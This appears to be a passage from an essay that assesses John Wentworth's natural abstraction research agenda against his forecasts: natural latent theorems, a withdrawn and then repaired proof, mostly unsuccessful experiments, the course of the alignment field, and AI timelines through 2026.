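- H(L|X₂) ≈ 0.058 bits, because the same side nearly always wins both batches.

Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within a few hundredths of one half. If the bias is 0.6, the chance that tails wins is less than one in a billion. The paper's general formula gives a looser bound of about 0.12 bits because it counts the larger redundancy error twice, and Wentworth and Lorell leave a tighter bound as an exercise. A direct calculation gives H(L|M) ≈ 0.041 bits, so the bound of 0.058 is fairly close.

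A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable. Every mediator therefore determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator, and it determines every redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, so they contain the same information.

However, many systems have no natural latent. With two observations, an exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value in both and the two are independent given that quantity. This condition adds a requirement to the Telephone Theorem's deterministic constraint. No theorem establishes that most physical systems come close to meeting the condition, so the other gap Soares identified, whether a small summary exists, remains open.

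### The Solomonoff version

The bound above assumes a probability distribution. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell published a version for Solomonoff inductors, a result Wentworth had wanted for years. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that no real computer can run. It considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter programs.

In this setting, the length of the shortest program that computes L from M replaces H(L|M), and the same argument works up to small error terms. A mediator and a redundant variable are still related in the same way, but the result applies to one particular dataset and doesn't require a distribution that the data came from. However, no algorithm can compute the lengths of the shortest programs in general.

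The researchers used this version to study how speakers settle on the meanings of words. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth gives this work as an example of using natural latents to pick out clusters of similar things. A reader of that post doubted that this was much progress, because they thought the theory did not distinguish individual objects, such as one rigid body, from categories like "tree", as linguists do from the outset.

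### Translating between two minds

The 2025 paper applies the central theorem to the question behind the natural abstraction hypothesis. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be, exactly when her latent is natural.

The central theorem, with Bob's latent as M, proves one direction. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

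The paper replaced one from 2024 that used stochastic latents. The earlier theorem also required the assumption that the two people's latents were independent given the observations, which is hard to justify for latents in different minds. A deterministic latent is a function of the observations, so the assumption holds automatically.

Three assumptions remain. First, Alice and Bob must divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Second, each of their latents must explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Without this requirement, Alice's latent could be a constant, which would meet her guarantee because a constant is a function of anything, but would contain no information. Third, Alice and Bob must make the same predictions. The theorem allows for errors in the naturality conditions, but Wentworth has acknowledged that it does not allow for even slight differences in predictions,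 and an AI's predictions will usually differ from a human's by more than that.

### A proof withdrawn and replaced

The deterministic definition made the theory simpler, but it might have excluded many concepts, such as the coin's bias. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, and each batch gives a good estimate of the bias but doesn't fix it exactly. Under the stochastic conditions, the bias has no mediation error and a redundancy error of half a bit for each batch, for a total of 1 bit. The redundancy error arises because a second 1,000 flips reduces the uncertainty about the bias by a factor of √2. A deterministic substitute is the share of heads in the first batch, sorted into ten equal bands. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the band, and the two batches still share about 1 bit of information given the band, for a total of about 1.4 bits.

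Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a substitute of this kind always exists. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. Formally, they wanted a constant C such that for every stochastic latent L there is a deterministic latent D with

I(X₁;X₂|D) + H(D|X₁) + H(D|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|L) + I(L;X₂|X₁) + I(L;X₁|X₂)].

They published their own proof that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. The problem had held up their work for three to four months, and they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the theorem. The proof first replaced L with a random draw from P(L|X₁), so that the new latent depended on X₁ alone. It then improved that latent until no error could be reduced without increasing another. Finally, it merged values of the latent that implied the same distribution for an observation,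 which left a deterministic variable.

The replacement step relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, another of their posts from 2025. According to the lemma, redrawing the latent makes its redundancy error at most nine times larger. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who were studying the proof as an exercise, found a case where the error grew more than tenfold. The proof shrinks all the errors towards zero and then uses an approximation that is accurate when two probabilities are nearly equal. But the shrinking reduces both probabilities at the same rate, so if one is twice the other, it stays twice the other and the approximation remains inaccurate.

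Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their numerical tests and attributed them to rounding errors. With Lorell's help, the group soon found examples in which the error grew without limit, so no larger constant could fix the lemma. Wentworth and Lorell then put the chance that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory" above 80%. The theorems in the paper on translation, which came out in September between the faulty proof and the discovery of the error, don't depend on the lemma.

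At the end of October, Lorell proved a version of the lemma using a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its square root, unlike the original measure, behaves like a distance, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. With this measure, each error after redrawing the latent is at most five times the sum of the original three errors. This rescued the idea behind the proof but not the original conjecture, and Lorell didn't yet have a strong reason to prefer the new measure.

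In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported strong numerical evidence for the conjecture. In their searches, the best deterministic latent's error was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. They nearly proved the conjecture for two variables that each take two equally likely values. For the general case, they hoped to show that a deterministic latent does badly only where every stochastic latent does too. Their plan used the smallest error among three simple latents (a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂). A reader pointed out that this plan fails for two strings that share half their bits, because all three simple latents do badly even though the shared bits are a perfect natural latent.

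Harwood and Gillen suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the problem within a year or two. Lorell proved the conjecture seven months later, in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically. Someone who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture confirmed that the proof established that statement too.

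Lorell's constant was C = 1,771, far above the 9 in the withdrawn proof. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees only that there is a deterministic latent with an error below about 18 bits, a bound too loose to be useful for most concepts. Other contributors, also working with AI, have since reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to just under 1 bit. One of them extended the theorem to any number of observations and showed that C must be at least 1.948. If the true value is near 2, as Lorell expects, using deterministic latents loses very little.

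The theorem bounds the three errors together. It cannot be strengthened to guarantee that the deterministic substitute matches the original latent on mediation while keeping its redundancy error within a fixed multiple of the original's. For a counterexample, let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a noisy copy of it, and let L equal X₁ with a small probability and otherwise carry no information. L has a slightly smaller mediation error than a constant latent, and very little redundancy error. Any deterministic latent with a smaller mediation error than a constant has a much larger redundancy error than L.

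The bounty question therefore has an answer. Wentworth and Lorell had called the problem a bottleneck, but a contributor who helped improve the constant did not think it was especially important to the natural abstractions programme.

### The three-year estimate

The table compares the results with the due date.

| Result | Date | Relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone Theorem | 2021 | Before the three years began |
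| Generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem | 2021 | Before the three years began |
| Maximum-entropy form | May 2022 | Within the three years, but never proved |
| Natural latents that tolerate approximation | December 2023 | Within the three years |
| Deterministic natural latents | July 2024 | Within the three years |
| Solomonoff version | July 2024 | Within the three years |
| Translation theorem in its deterministic form | September 2025 | Nine months after the due date |
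| Stochastic latents imply deterministic ones | August 2026 | Twenty months after the due date |

Wentworth met the part of the estimate about what an abstraction is. By December 2024 he and Lorell had an exact definition, a proof that it picks out the same information for different observers, and error bounds for finite systems. None of these existed in 2021. The later results simplified and generalized this part without changing its basic idea.

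Wentworth did not meet the rest of his forecasts. By the end of 2024, none of the questions about agents and their goals that he had listed in 2021 had an answer that met his own standard. The closest was a model of an agent that he and Lorell developed in 2024. He wrote that it settled his most pressing confusions about what kind of object human values are, but it was a proposal without a general proof.

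The list of questions and Wentworth's own account both show that the three-year forecast was missed, even with the extra year that its loose wording might allow. In December 2022 he thought theory was progressing "considerably faster than expected". But in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, a year after the core concepts were due, he described natural latents as "the first core mathematical piece of the future theory", with the representation of abstractions and the laws connecting them still to be worked out.

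## Checking the promised tools and experiments

The abstraction thermometer needs an algorithm that takes a description of a system and computes its natural abstractions. In April 2021, nine days after announcing the project, Wentworth published one that worked on a simple kind of system. Most later experiments were attempts to get similar results on more realistic systems.

### Why an exact calculation is infeasible

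*Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021) represents a system as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. To find the abstractions of one group of variables, X, a program has to work out which values of X give the same probabilities for a distant group, Y, after averaging over the noise in between.

Complexity theorists call this problem #P-hard. Problems in the better-known class NP ask whether a puzzle has a solution, while #P problems ask how many solutions it has. Counting is at least as hard, because anyone who knows the number also knows whether it is zero. To see why abstraction involves counting, suppose the noise consists of n fair coin flips, and Y equals 1 exactly when the flips satisfy some logical formula. Then

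P(Y = 1) = (number of combinations that satisfy the formula) / 2ⁿ.

A program that could always calculate this probability exactly could therefore count the solutions of any formula. Trying every combination is impractical even for 300 flips, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

This result concerns the worst case, and particular systems may be much easier. Wentworth concluded only that a practical method would need approximations from the start.

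Storing the answer is also difficult. In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he gives the example of predicting the state of one chunk of a chair from another. If a chunk has 20 patches of wood and each patch can be in 10 states, a full table of probabilities needs 10²⁰ entries. He reasons that a more compact format must exist, since human brains store concepts without using exponential space.

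### The linear demonstration

The calculation becomes easy if every variable follows a normal distribution and depends linearly on its causes. Wentworth built a network of 50,000 such variables. He placed them on a flat surface and joined neighbours in a mesh of triangles, so that most pairs were far apart, as they are in physical space. Each variable was a randomly weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise:

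x = Wx + ε, and therefore x = (I − W)⁻¹ε,

where W contains the weights and ε the noise. If the noise has variance σ², the covariances between all the variables are

σ²(I − W)⁻¹[(I − W)⁻¹]ᵀ,

which a computer can find with ordinary matrix operations. The physical picture he had in mind was a solid object whose molecules interact elastically while heat jostles them.

He then chose two distant neighbourhoods, X with 109 variables and Y with 129, and measured how many numbers about X an observer needs in order to predict Y. With averages of zero, the best prediction is

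E[Y|X] = C(Y,X) C(X,X)⁻¹ X,

where C(Y,X) is the matrix of covariances between Y and X. The uncertainty around this prediction doesn't depend on X. If C(Y,X) has rank r, then r numbers calculated from X therefore carry everything that X reveals about Y. The rank equals the number of nonzero singular values, which measure the sizes of the independent components of a matrix.

Wentworth did this for neighbourhoods 1 and 2, and then for neighbourhoods 1 and 3. The five largest singular values were roughly:

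| Neighbourhoods | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 600,000 | 120 | 0.19 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 1 and 3 | 750 billion | 59 billion | 250 million | 2,200 | 15 |

He didn't trust values smaller than about a hundred-millionth of the largest, because rounding errors can produce them. That left about three in each row. Even counting every value that might be real, he needed at most seven numbers for the first pair and eight for the second.

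The two summaries of neighbourhood 1 also largely agreed. Their two main components had correlations of about 0.996, so nearly the same information about neighbourhood 1 was relevant in both distant places. Other runs gave similar results, with summaries of two to five numbers, except when the program picked neighbourhoods that were very close together or overlapped.

The variables on a neighbourhood's boundary are always a complete summary, because all influence between the neighbourhood and the outside passes through them. To test whether the method was merely finding these variables, Wentworth enlarged a neighbourhood step by step. The number of boundary variables grew, but the size of the summary the method found stayed the same.

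To check his choice of network, he also tried a completely random one, where any two variables are only a few steps apart and he expected the method to do badly. It worked better than he expected, with summaries of about 10 to 12 numbers, but summaries for different distant neighbourhoods didn't reliably agree. The summary is trivially small with very small weights, because noise erases everything over a distance, and also with very large weights, because the whole system moves together. He chose weights at the boundary between these cases and argued that a system that abstracts well there should do so everywhere.

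A reader pointed out that the network contains nothing like a living thing or a machine. These adjust many of their parts to keep some quantity steady, which creates coordinated patterns that random weights would rarely produce. The network also has no human concepts to compare with its summaries, so the demonstration supports abstractability in one artificial setting but does not test human-compatibility.

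Wentworth thought the method would work directly on physical systems with little noise and no chaos, which in practice means systems with friction in most of their moving parts. He saw little immediate use for it on neural networks. A suitable network would have to be large, deep and close to linear, ideally with normally distributed variables.

### Why the method failed on chaotic systems

His next idea was to treat more complex systems as linear within small regions. For each region, he would calculate how quickly nearby trajectories separate (the Lyapunov exponent) and deduce what information the system loses. He expected this to work for at least some chaotic systems.

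It failed because chaos depends on what happens outside the region. A chaotic system keeps returning arbitrarily close to its earlier states without exactly repeating them, so its trajectory has to leave the small region, go round a long loop and come back. The loop affects which information survives, but a linear approximation made inside the region doesn't describe the loop.

For example, a number between 0 and 1 can be doubled repeatedly in two ways. Plain doubling lets the number keep growing, while wrap-around doubling discards the whole-number part each time, so 0.8 becomes 0.6 rather than 1.6. Both rules double any small difference between two starting numbers, and within almost any small region they have the same linear approximation.

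Wrap-around doubling loses information about the starting number, while plain doubling does not. After 20 steps of plain doubling, dividing by 2²⁰ recovers the starting number. Wrap-around doubling deletes the first binary digit at every step, so after 20 steps the first 20 digits are gone. An observer who had measured only those digits could no longer predict anything. Examining small regions one at a time could not reveal this difference.

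The same problem arises with a gas. Each molecule keeps its velocity between collisions, so an analysis of a short enough period would count every velocity as conserved, even though collisions soon erase that information.

Wentworth had hoped to move quickly between engineering, experiment and theory. Without a linear method for chaotic systems, he returned to what he called "glacially slow theorizing", which led to the Telephone Theorem.

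In September 2021, Wentworth felt "very close" to the project's first big milestone, a program that takes a low-level simulation and returns its natural abstractions. But he still had to find out what form the conserved quantities take, prove the maximum-entropy formula and devise an efficient algorithm for finding its terms. When a reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* asked what software and computing power the experiments would use, Wentworth replied that he would post the details "when the time comes".

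### The missed deadline of June 2022

Three months later, he forecast that the algorithms would be ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he wrote that this "basically didn't happen". The engineers who were supposed to apply the algorithms to interpretability therefore could not do so.

Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade had both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to fixed rules about their neighbours. People watching the grid see objects in it, such as the glider, a pattern of five living cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. A successful algorithm should find such objects without being given them in advance. Both attempts "basically did not work", and Wentworth had not written them up, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the theory or the programs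 were at fault.

He also said that he had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of 2022, which he came to regard as a mistake. He had also spent time training new researchers, mostly in the MATS programme, and writing introductory arguments about alignment strategies. These activities left him less time than planned for both theory and its application.

Lost time is only part of the explanation. Wentworth wrote that a computational experiment takes him a few days or perhaps two weeks, that theoretical work takes far longer, and that theory had again held him back. More programming time would probably not have produced the algorithms by June. He might have finished the theory sooner with fewer trips, but the update gives no estimate of how much sooner.

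He thought theory had advanced considerably faster than expected and its application slightly slower. He recognised that this could be a sign that the theory was becoming disconnected from reality, but thought the gap was still too small to worry about much. He also reported a satisfying proof of the maximum-entropy form for Bayes nets, which he had not yet written up, and planned to implement the algorithms it implied next. A year later, he and Lorell were building on natural latents instead.

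### A partial success with handwritten digits

In 2022, Wentworth had more success with an experiment that looked for natural abstractions in a small generative network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. This kind of network turns a list of numbers, here called the code, into an image. He had already tried a different experiment on a network that classifies digits, but a few images that the network got wrong or barely got right dominated every result.

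For the generative network, he calculated how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes slightly. These rates form a matrix J, and for small changes

change in image ≈ J × change in code.

The singular values of J show which changes to the image are possible. A large singular value corresponds to something that a small change in the code can easily alter, perhaps the slant of a digit. A value near zero corresponds to a change that the network can't make from that starting point.

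If the small changes in the code are random and independent, the covariance between two chunks of the image, A and B, is proportional to J_A J_Bᵀ, where J_A and J_B are the rows of J for those chunks. The experiment was therefore close to a local version of the linear demonstration. A reader of the 2021 post had suggested this use of J.

Wentworth found codes that made two separately trained networks produce nearly the same image, then compared the changes each network could make to it. He reported that these changes roughly matched. He also reported that non-adjacent chunks of an image depended strongly on the same few directions in the code and were otherwise nearly independent, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

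He called this rough testing because he hadn't carefully derived the predictions from the theory. The agreement between networks is fairly weak evidence for convergence, because both had trained on the same data, and any network that learns to draw those digits well should also learn how they vary. Networks that work quite differently inside can produce the same images, so the experiment revealed little about how either one stores its concepts.

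### The image editor

By late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had a theory of natural latents that tolerates approximation. They spent the next three to four months trying to use it to build an image editor. They planned to take a standard image generator, find natural latents inside it and let users change them. Others had already built editors that change a network's internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell hoped natural latents would match human concepts better, so that each control would change a recognisable feature in a natural way.

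They called the approach a speedrun of the theory-practice gap because they tried the easiest and crudest option at every step. They thought it would probably fail, but they expected to learn why if it did and to save a lot of time if it worked.

The editor "did not work very well", and they learned little from its failure. At the end of 2024, Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake".

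The failure is only weak evidence against natural latents, probably because the method was so crude. It took shortcuts at every step, and any of them could have caused the failure. But the theory still lacks the practical support that the editor was supposed to provide. Wentworth said that the editor did about as well as the digit experiment, but that he and Lorell had set a higher bar, such as moving one person's head.

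The failure also left his 2023 forecast of a simple product, which depended on successful experiments, untested.

Editing images through a network's internal concepts was feasible. *Painting with Concepts* describes a public tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that lets people paint concepts into pictures made by the image generator SDXL-Turbo. Goodfire's researchers found the concepts by another method, so the tool doesn't support the theory of natural latents. But it does mean that the earlier editor's failure can't be explained by such a product being impossible.

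One of the open problems in the 2025 update to *The Plan* directly affects image editing. Natural latents summarise what distant parts of a system have in common, but they don't specify how to fill in the details of a small area. A program would first have to generate a realistic boundary for the area, and Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to do that. An editor that changes a high-level variable has to redraw the affected pixels, so it needs some solution to this problem. It can rely on the generator for one, since the theory doesn't yet provide it.

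### Fluids and a second image project

Later in 2024, the two researchers spent several weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics. Simulating every small swirl in a large body of air or water takes too much computing power, so engineers simulate the large movements and represent the small ones with a few statistics. They have to choose those statistics and program each level by hand. If natural latents could identify the right statistics automatically, a simulator could be much faster without losing accuracy. Wentworth thought the ideal version would make all existing fluid simulators obsolete.

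By December 2024, this work had produced nothing notable. He and Lorell were then working on another project with an image generator, which he said they might write about later.

The 2025 update reports no results from either project. By then the researchers had returned to theory. Judging by one of their open problems, a fluid simulator would have been premature, because it has to calculate how its variables change and natural latents don't supply the laws governing those changes.

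### Why they chose images instead of text

By 2024, most interpretability researchers were studying language models, and Wentworth called this a mistake. He wants to learn about patterns in the physical world, such as people and trees. Pixels relate fairly directly to physical objects, whereas words are high-level descriptions of them. A researcher might find a statistical relationship between the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model without knowing what it implies about actual humans and dogs.

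Several readers disagreed. One said that images are messier than text because they show a three-dimensional scene from one angle in particular lighting, while words correspond more closely to the concepts people use. Wentworth answered that turning raw data into concepts is one of the main things researchers need to understand, and that much of that work is already done in text. Another reader argued that many questions about how networks learn and store information don't depend on whether the data are words or pictures.

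Images are a sensible choice for testing natural abstractions. An experiment that starts with words can't show how a system forms the concept of a dog from lower-level information, because people have already supplied the word. This argument for images is much weaker when the goal is to study what a particular language model knows.

Another reader suggested biology or artificial life, where researchers have long studied how organised wholes arise from simple parts. Wentworth agreed that systems biology is one of the main fields where his tools should eventually apply, but he thought these fields had too little general theory to help cross the gap between theory and practice.

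### Later tests by other researchers

Readers have also proposed more direct tests. In one proposal, a network receives observations X₁, …, Xₙ and learns to output a summary L that makes them as close to independent as possible. It would minimise a loss such as

D[P(X₁, …, Xₙ|L) ‖ P(X₁|L) × … × P(Xₙ|L)] + a penalty for the information in L,

where D measures the difference between two probability distributions. Without the penalty, the network could simply copy all the observations. Researchers could then compare the summaries that different networks find with each other and with human concepts. They could start with a system such as the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists already understand well. This would test mediation directly, though the loss doesn't require L to be recoverable from each observation.

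*Natural Abstraction*, an index of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, includes entries up to September 2025. None of the posts has a title that mentions testing natural latents on a trained network, though some may describe such tests in their text, and researchers may have published tests elsewhere. The numerical searches that Harwood and Gillen reported in 2026 tested a mathematical conjecture about small probability distributions and did not involve finding concepts in a network.

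The index does link to many studies that compare networks with one another or with human brains. Much of the recent debate about convergence concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that large networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training goals and data differ. They compare networks using kernels, which are tables of how similar a network's representations of each pair of inputs are. By this measure, two networks have similar representations if the same pairs are similar in both, even if their internal variables look quite different.

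*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that networks are converging in this sense but rejects the conclusion that they are discovering an independent reality. In the mathematical analysis behind the hypothesis, the networks approach a measure of which observations tend to occur together, and that measure depends on where the data came from. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) likewise disputes that similarities between networks and brains show that all capable systems will reach universal representations.

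*An Ontology of Representations* (2026) makes a similar argument against the natural abstraction hypothesis, while accepting the mathematics of natural latents. Image networks often learn to detect edges, but this agreement is unsurprising because edge detection is close to the best way to encode local features of an image. There is much less evidence that networks agree on concepts such as "dog". Defenders can reply that networks will agree more as they learn from broader data. According to the post, however, even a collection of photographs, satellite images and medical scans contains only what people chose to measure with instruments they designed.

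One reader of that post reported experiments that partly support each side. The reader trained the same kind of network to learn which things occur close together in time. A network that reached 97% accuracy in training had memorised its data, and what it learned didn't transfer to new material. When there was too much data to memorise, accuracy fell to about 43%, but the network learned concepts that applied to novels it hadn't seen. Similar networks can therefore learn very different things depending on how much they have to compress. But shuffling the order of the data removed 95% of the effect, so what the networks learned also depended on real structure in the sequence.

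The way networks learn may limit convergence too. A reader of the 2025 update noted that ordinary training improves a network through small changes. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, the number of steps needed to find it is exponential in 1,000. If the network can learn the parts in useful groups of no more than 50, the number is exponential in 50. Two networks in the same environment could therefore form different concepts if only one had a feasible route to a given solution.

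These comparisons are relevant to the convergence claim, but they aren't the experiment Wentworth proposed, in which researchers already know the environment's natural abstractions. Two networks can agree without having learned a natural abstraction, especially if they share their training data.

### The three experiments proposed in 2021

The table gives the status of each experiment in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

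| Claim | Proposed experiment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | Simulate a realistic system and check whether a small summary carries the information that matters far away | Partly done. The linear network had small summaries, and the digit generator gave a rough local result. The Game of Life attempts failed, and the fluid work had no notable result by December 2024. |
| Human-compatibility | Run the same kind of simulation and check whether people recognise the summaries | No successful test reported. The Game of Life attempts found no usable abstractions, and the image editor worked poorly. |
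| Convergence | Train networks in an environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside them | Not reported in the proposed form. Two digit generators agreed on how images could vary, and other researchers have found similarities between networks, but without known abstractions to check against. |

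## Checking the forecasts about the research field and the arrival of advanced AI

Wentworth could prove theorems and build tools himself, but the Plan also depended on other people. He expected AI companies to need a decade or more to build AGI. He also expected alignment researchers to settle on shared problems and methods, which he called a "crucial load-bearing part of my model" in the original 2021 post, *The Plan*.

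### Convergence on interpretability

In December 2022, John Wentworth gave a 40% chance that the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one to two years. The 2022 update to *The Plan* describes what he thought this would look like. Researchers would talk more about strategies for directly reading and writing a network's concepts and less about complicated training schemes, and they would debate which targets, such as human values or corrigibility, a network can express. He expected interpretability researchers to adopt his view of their job fairly quickly, because their experiments gave them constant feedback.

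Interpretability did become more respected. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, describes reverse-engineering networks as "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". By the end of 2024, the leading method was to look for sparse features, which are patterns inside a network that are each active for only a few inputs and often match a recognisable concept.

Other approaches also kept their supporters. When Wentworth attacked mainstream alignment research in December 2024, an organiser of a conference he had praised defended several examples of it, including a tool for finding sparse features, supervising AIs by having them debate each other, and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Only the first is interpretability, and Wentworth had expected training schemes like debate to lose favour.

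Many interpretability researchers had not adopted Wentworth's view either. One told him that month that the field was still asking basic questions about how circuits combine inside a network, and that checking whether an AI will kill people was "way too advanced for where we're at". Wentworth answered that this was the problem, because the field was studying structures inside networks without a way to relate them to things in the world.

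The forecast came true on the generous reading, in which convergence means movement towards interpretability, and its Brier score is 0.36. The strict reading required more than half of technical alignment researchers to be mainly decoding networks by December 2024. Nobody can be certain without a headcount, but the range of active approaches makes a majority unlikely, and without a majority the score is 0.16. On that reading, Wentworth was right to put the chance below one half, although he had based much of his optimism on an outcome he considered less likely than not.

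### Why Wentworth gave up on a field-wide paradigm

In December 2024, Wentworth wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that his hope of the field developing a paradigm was "basically dead". He accepted that a partial paradigm had formed, but thought it had formed around the wrong problems. He compared most researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

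Wentworth's main explanation was selection. Suppose one newcomer works on getting an AI to report what it really knows, while another works on debate between AIs. After a few months, the first understands why the problem is hard, has nothing to show and moves to policy work. The second has some small results, so funders keep paying for more. If this keeps happening, the field fills up with people working on easier problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth also thought that progress on the hard problems took roughly the technical background of a physics postdoc, which most recruits lacked. In 2022 he estimated that his training programme saved new researchers at least three years, but by 2024 he thought nothing could replace years of technical study.

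Later reviewers of the post disagreed about its value. One said that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical backgrounds of people in the MATS training programme, and that researchers are often right to choose problems they can solve. Another found the account of incentives insightful but thought people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem. Wentworth noted that the selection argument doesn't prove the easy problems are the wrong ones. This dispute matters little for the forecast, because Wentworth and his critics agreed that most of the field had not taken up the problems he considered central.

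The forecast also fits badly with advice he gave in December 2022, when he warned, in a discussion of his plans, against strategies that require some "we" to act together. He said a plan should depend only on what the planner can do and what other people will predictably do anyway. He thought convergence on interpretability met this standard because researchers were already moving that way. If his later account of their incentives is correct, it was predictable that they would do something else.

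After giving up on a field-wide paradigm, he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell now assumed they would have to do more of the work themselves, with help from a smaller group on narrower projects.

### The paradigm forecast in late 2026

The five years Wentworth allowed for a paradigm end in December 2026. He had described two routes to a paradigm. One was the abstraction thermometer, which does not yet exist, and the other was a set of "selection theorems", mathematical results about the internal structures, such as modularity, that training or evolution tends to produce.

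Other researchers took up the second route. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible solutions, probably had the right conceptual picture. Two years later he still considered it a likely foundation, but wrote that it did not answer the main question of how networks represent their environment. The reader who had pointed out that real training proceeds by small changes objected that the standard theory ignores this. So researchers had not agreed on the basic theory, let alone on tools built from it.

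*What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field by a former OpenAI researcher, uses the word "paradigm" and argues that "pragmatic alignment" won at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Under this approach, researchers accepted almost any argument that a project would help AI go well, including arguments for building stronger models. The history concludes that the distinction between alignment research and ordinary AI development has lost most of its meaning. This is a critic's account, and it describes a shared attitude more than a shared method. If it is roughly right, the field has no agreed standard for what counts as progress on alignment, and the field-wide forecast has failed.

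Wentworth's fallback forecast, that he would at least have a workable paradigm himself, has not come true either. The mathematics of natural latents comes closest and meets part of it. Harwood and Gillen used his definitions to find a false lemma, others later improved Lorell's bound, and everyone accepted the same standard of proof. The group therefore had a shared problem and a way to settle disagreements about it. But the paradigm was supposed to let researchers measure whether a network has a given concept, and no outsider can yet do that by following Wentworth's instructions. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he called the study of how networks store abstractions "wide open".

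### How the AI timelines changed

In 2021, Wentworth's median estimate was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away. He explained his reasoning in 2022. He thought AI needed about one more advance as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design that language models use, to reach human level. The transformer had arrived about five years after the deep-learning boom began, and another five years had passed since then, so by simple extrapolation the next advance was due. But he expected it to be harder, and he didn't want to rely on one unusually short gap.

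He put a 20–30% chance on AGI in about five years, around the end of 2027. If a couple of years passed without a major advance, he would move his estimate later. He also gave 5–10% to a route that needed no such advance, in which someone connects many GPT-style models and they achieve more by communicating with each other, as humans did through culture.

Two years later, OpenAI's reasoning models had led him to split his estimate. He expected about ten years if the models were overrated, which he thought more likely, and two or three years if they were not. The longer estimate was still within his original range.

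### AI progress up to December 2026

Wentworth thought an AI winter was likely by about the end of 2025 if the excitement was overblown, but none came. According to *What just happened?*, AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Expectations of early AGI changed much more than progress did. They rose after the first reasoning models, fell during 2025 and rose again in early 2026, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*.

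The missing winter is evidence for the shorter timeline. Suppose Wentworth had put 60% on the excitement being overblown, with a 70% chance of a winter in that case and no chance otherwise. (He gave no such numbers, so these are only an illustration.) After a period without a winter, the chance that the excitement was overblown falls to

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 31%.

Direct measurements also show rapid progress. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

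The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A measured horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

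AI has also solved major problems in mathematics. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The agents' success makes Wentworth's 5–10% estimate for large groups of cooperating models look low, although the agents are not AGI.

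The test for the shorter timeline is criticality, or autonomous self-improvement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the speedup. Mowshowitz added that a simple extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away.

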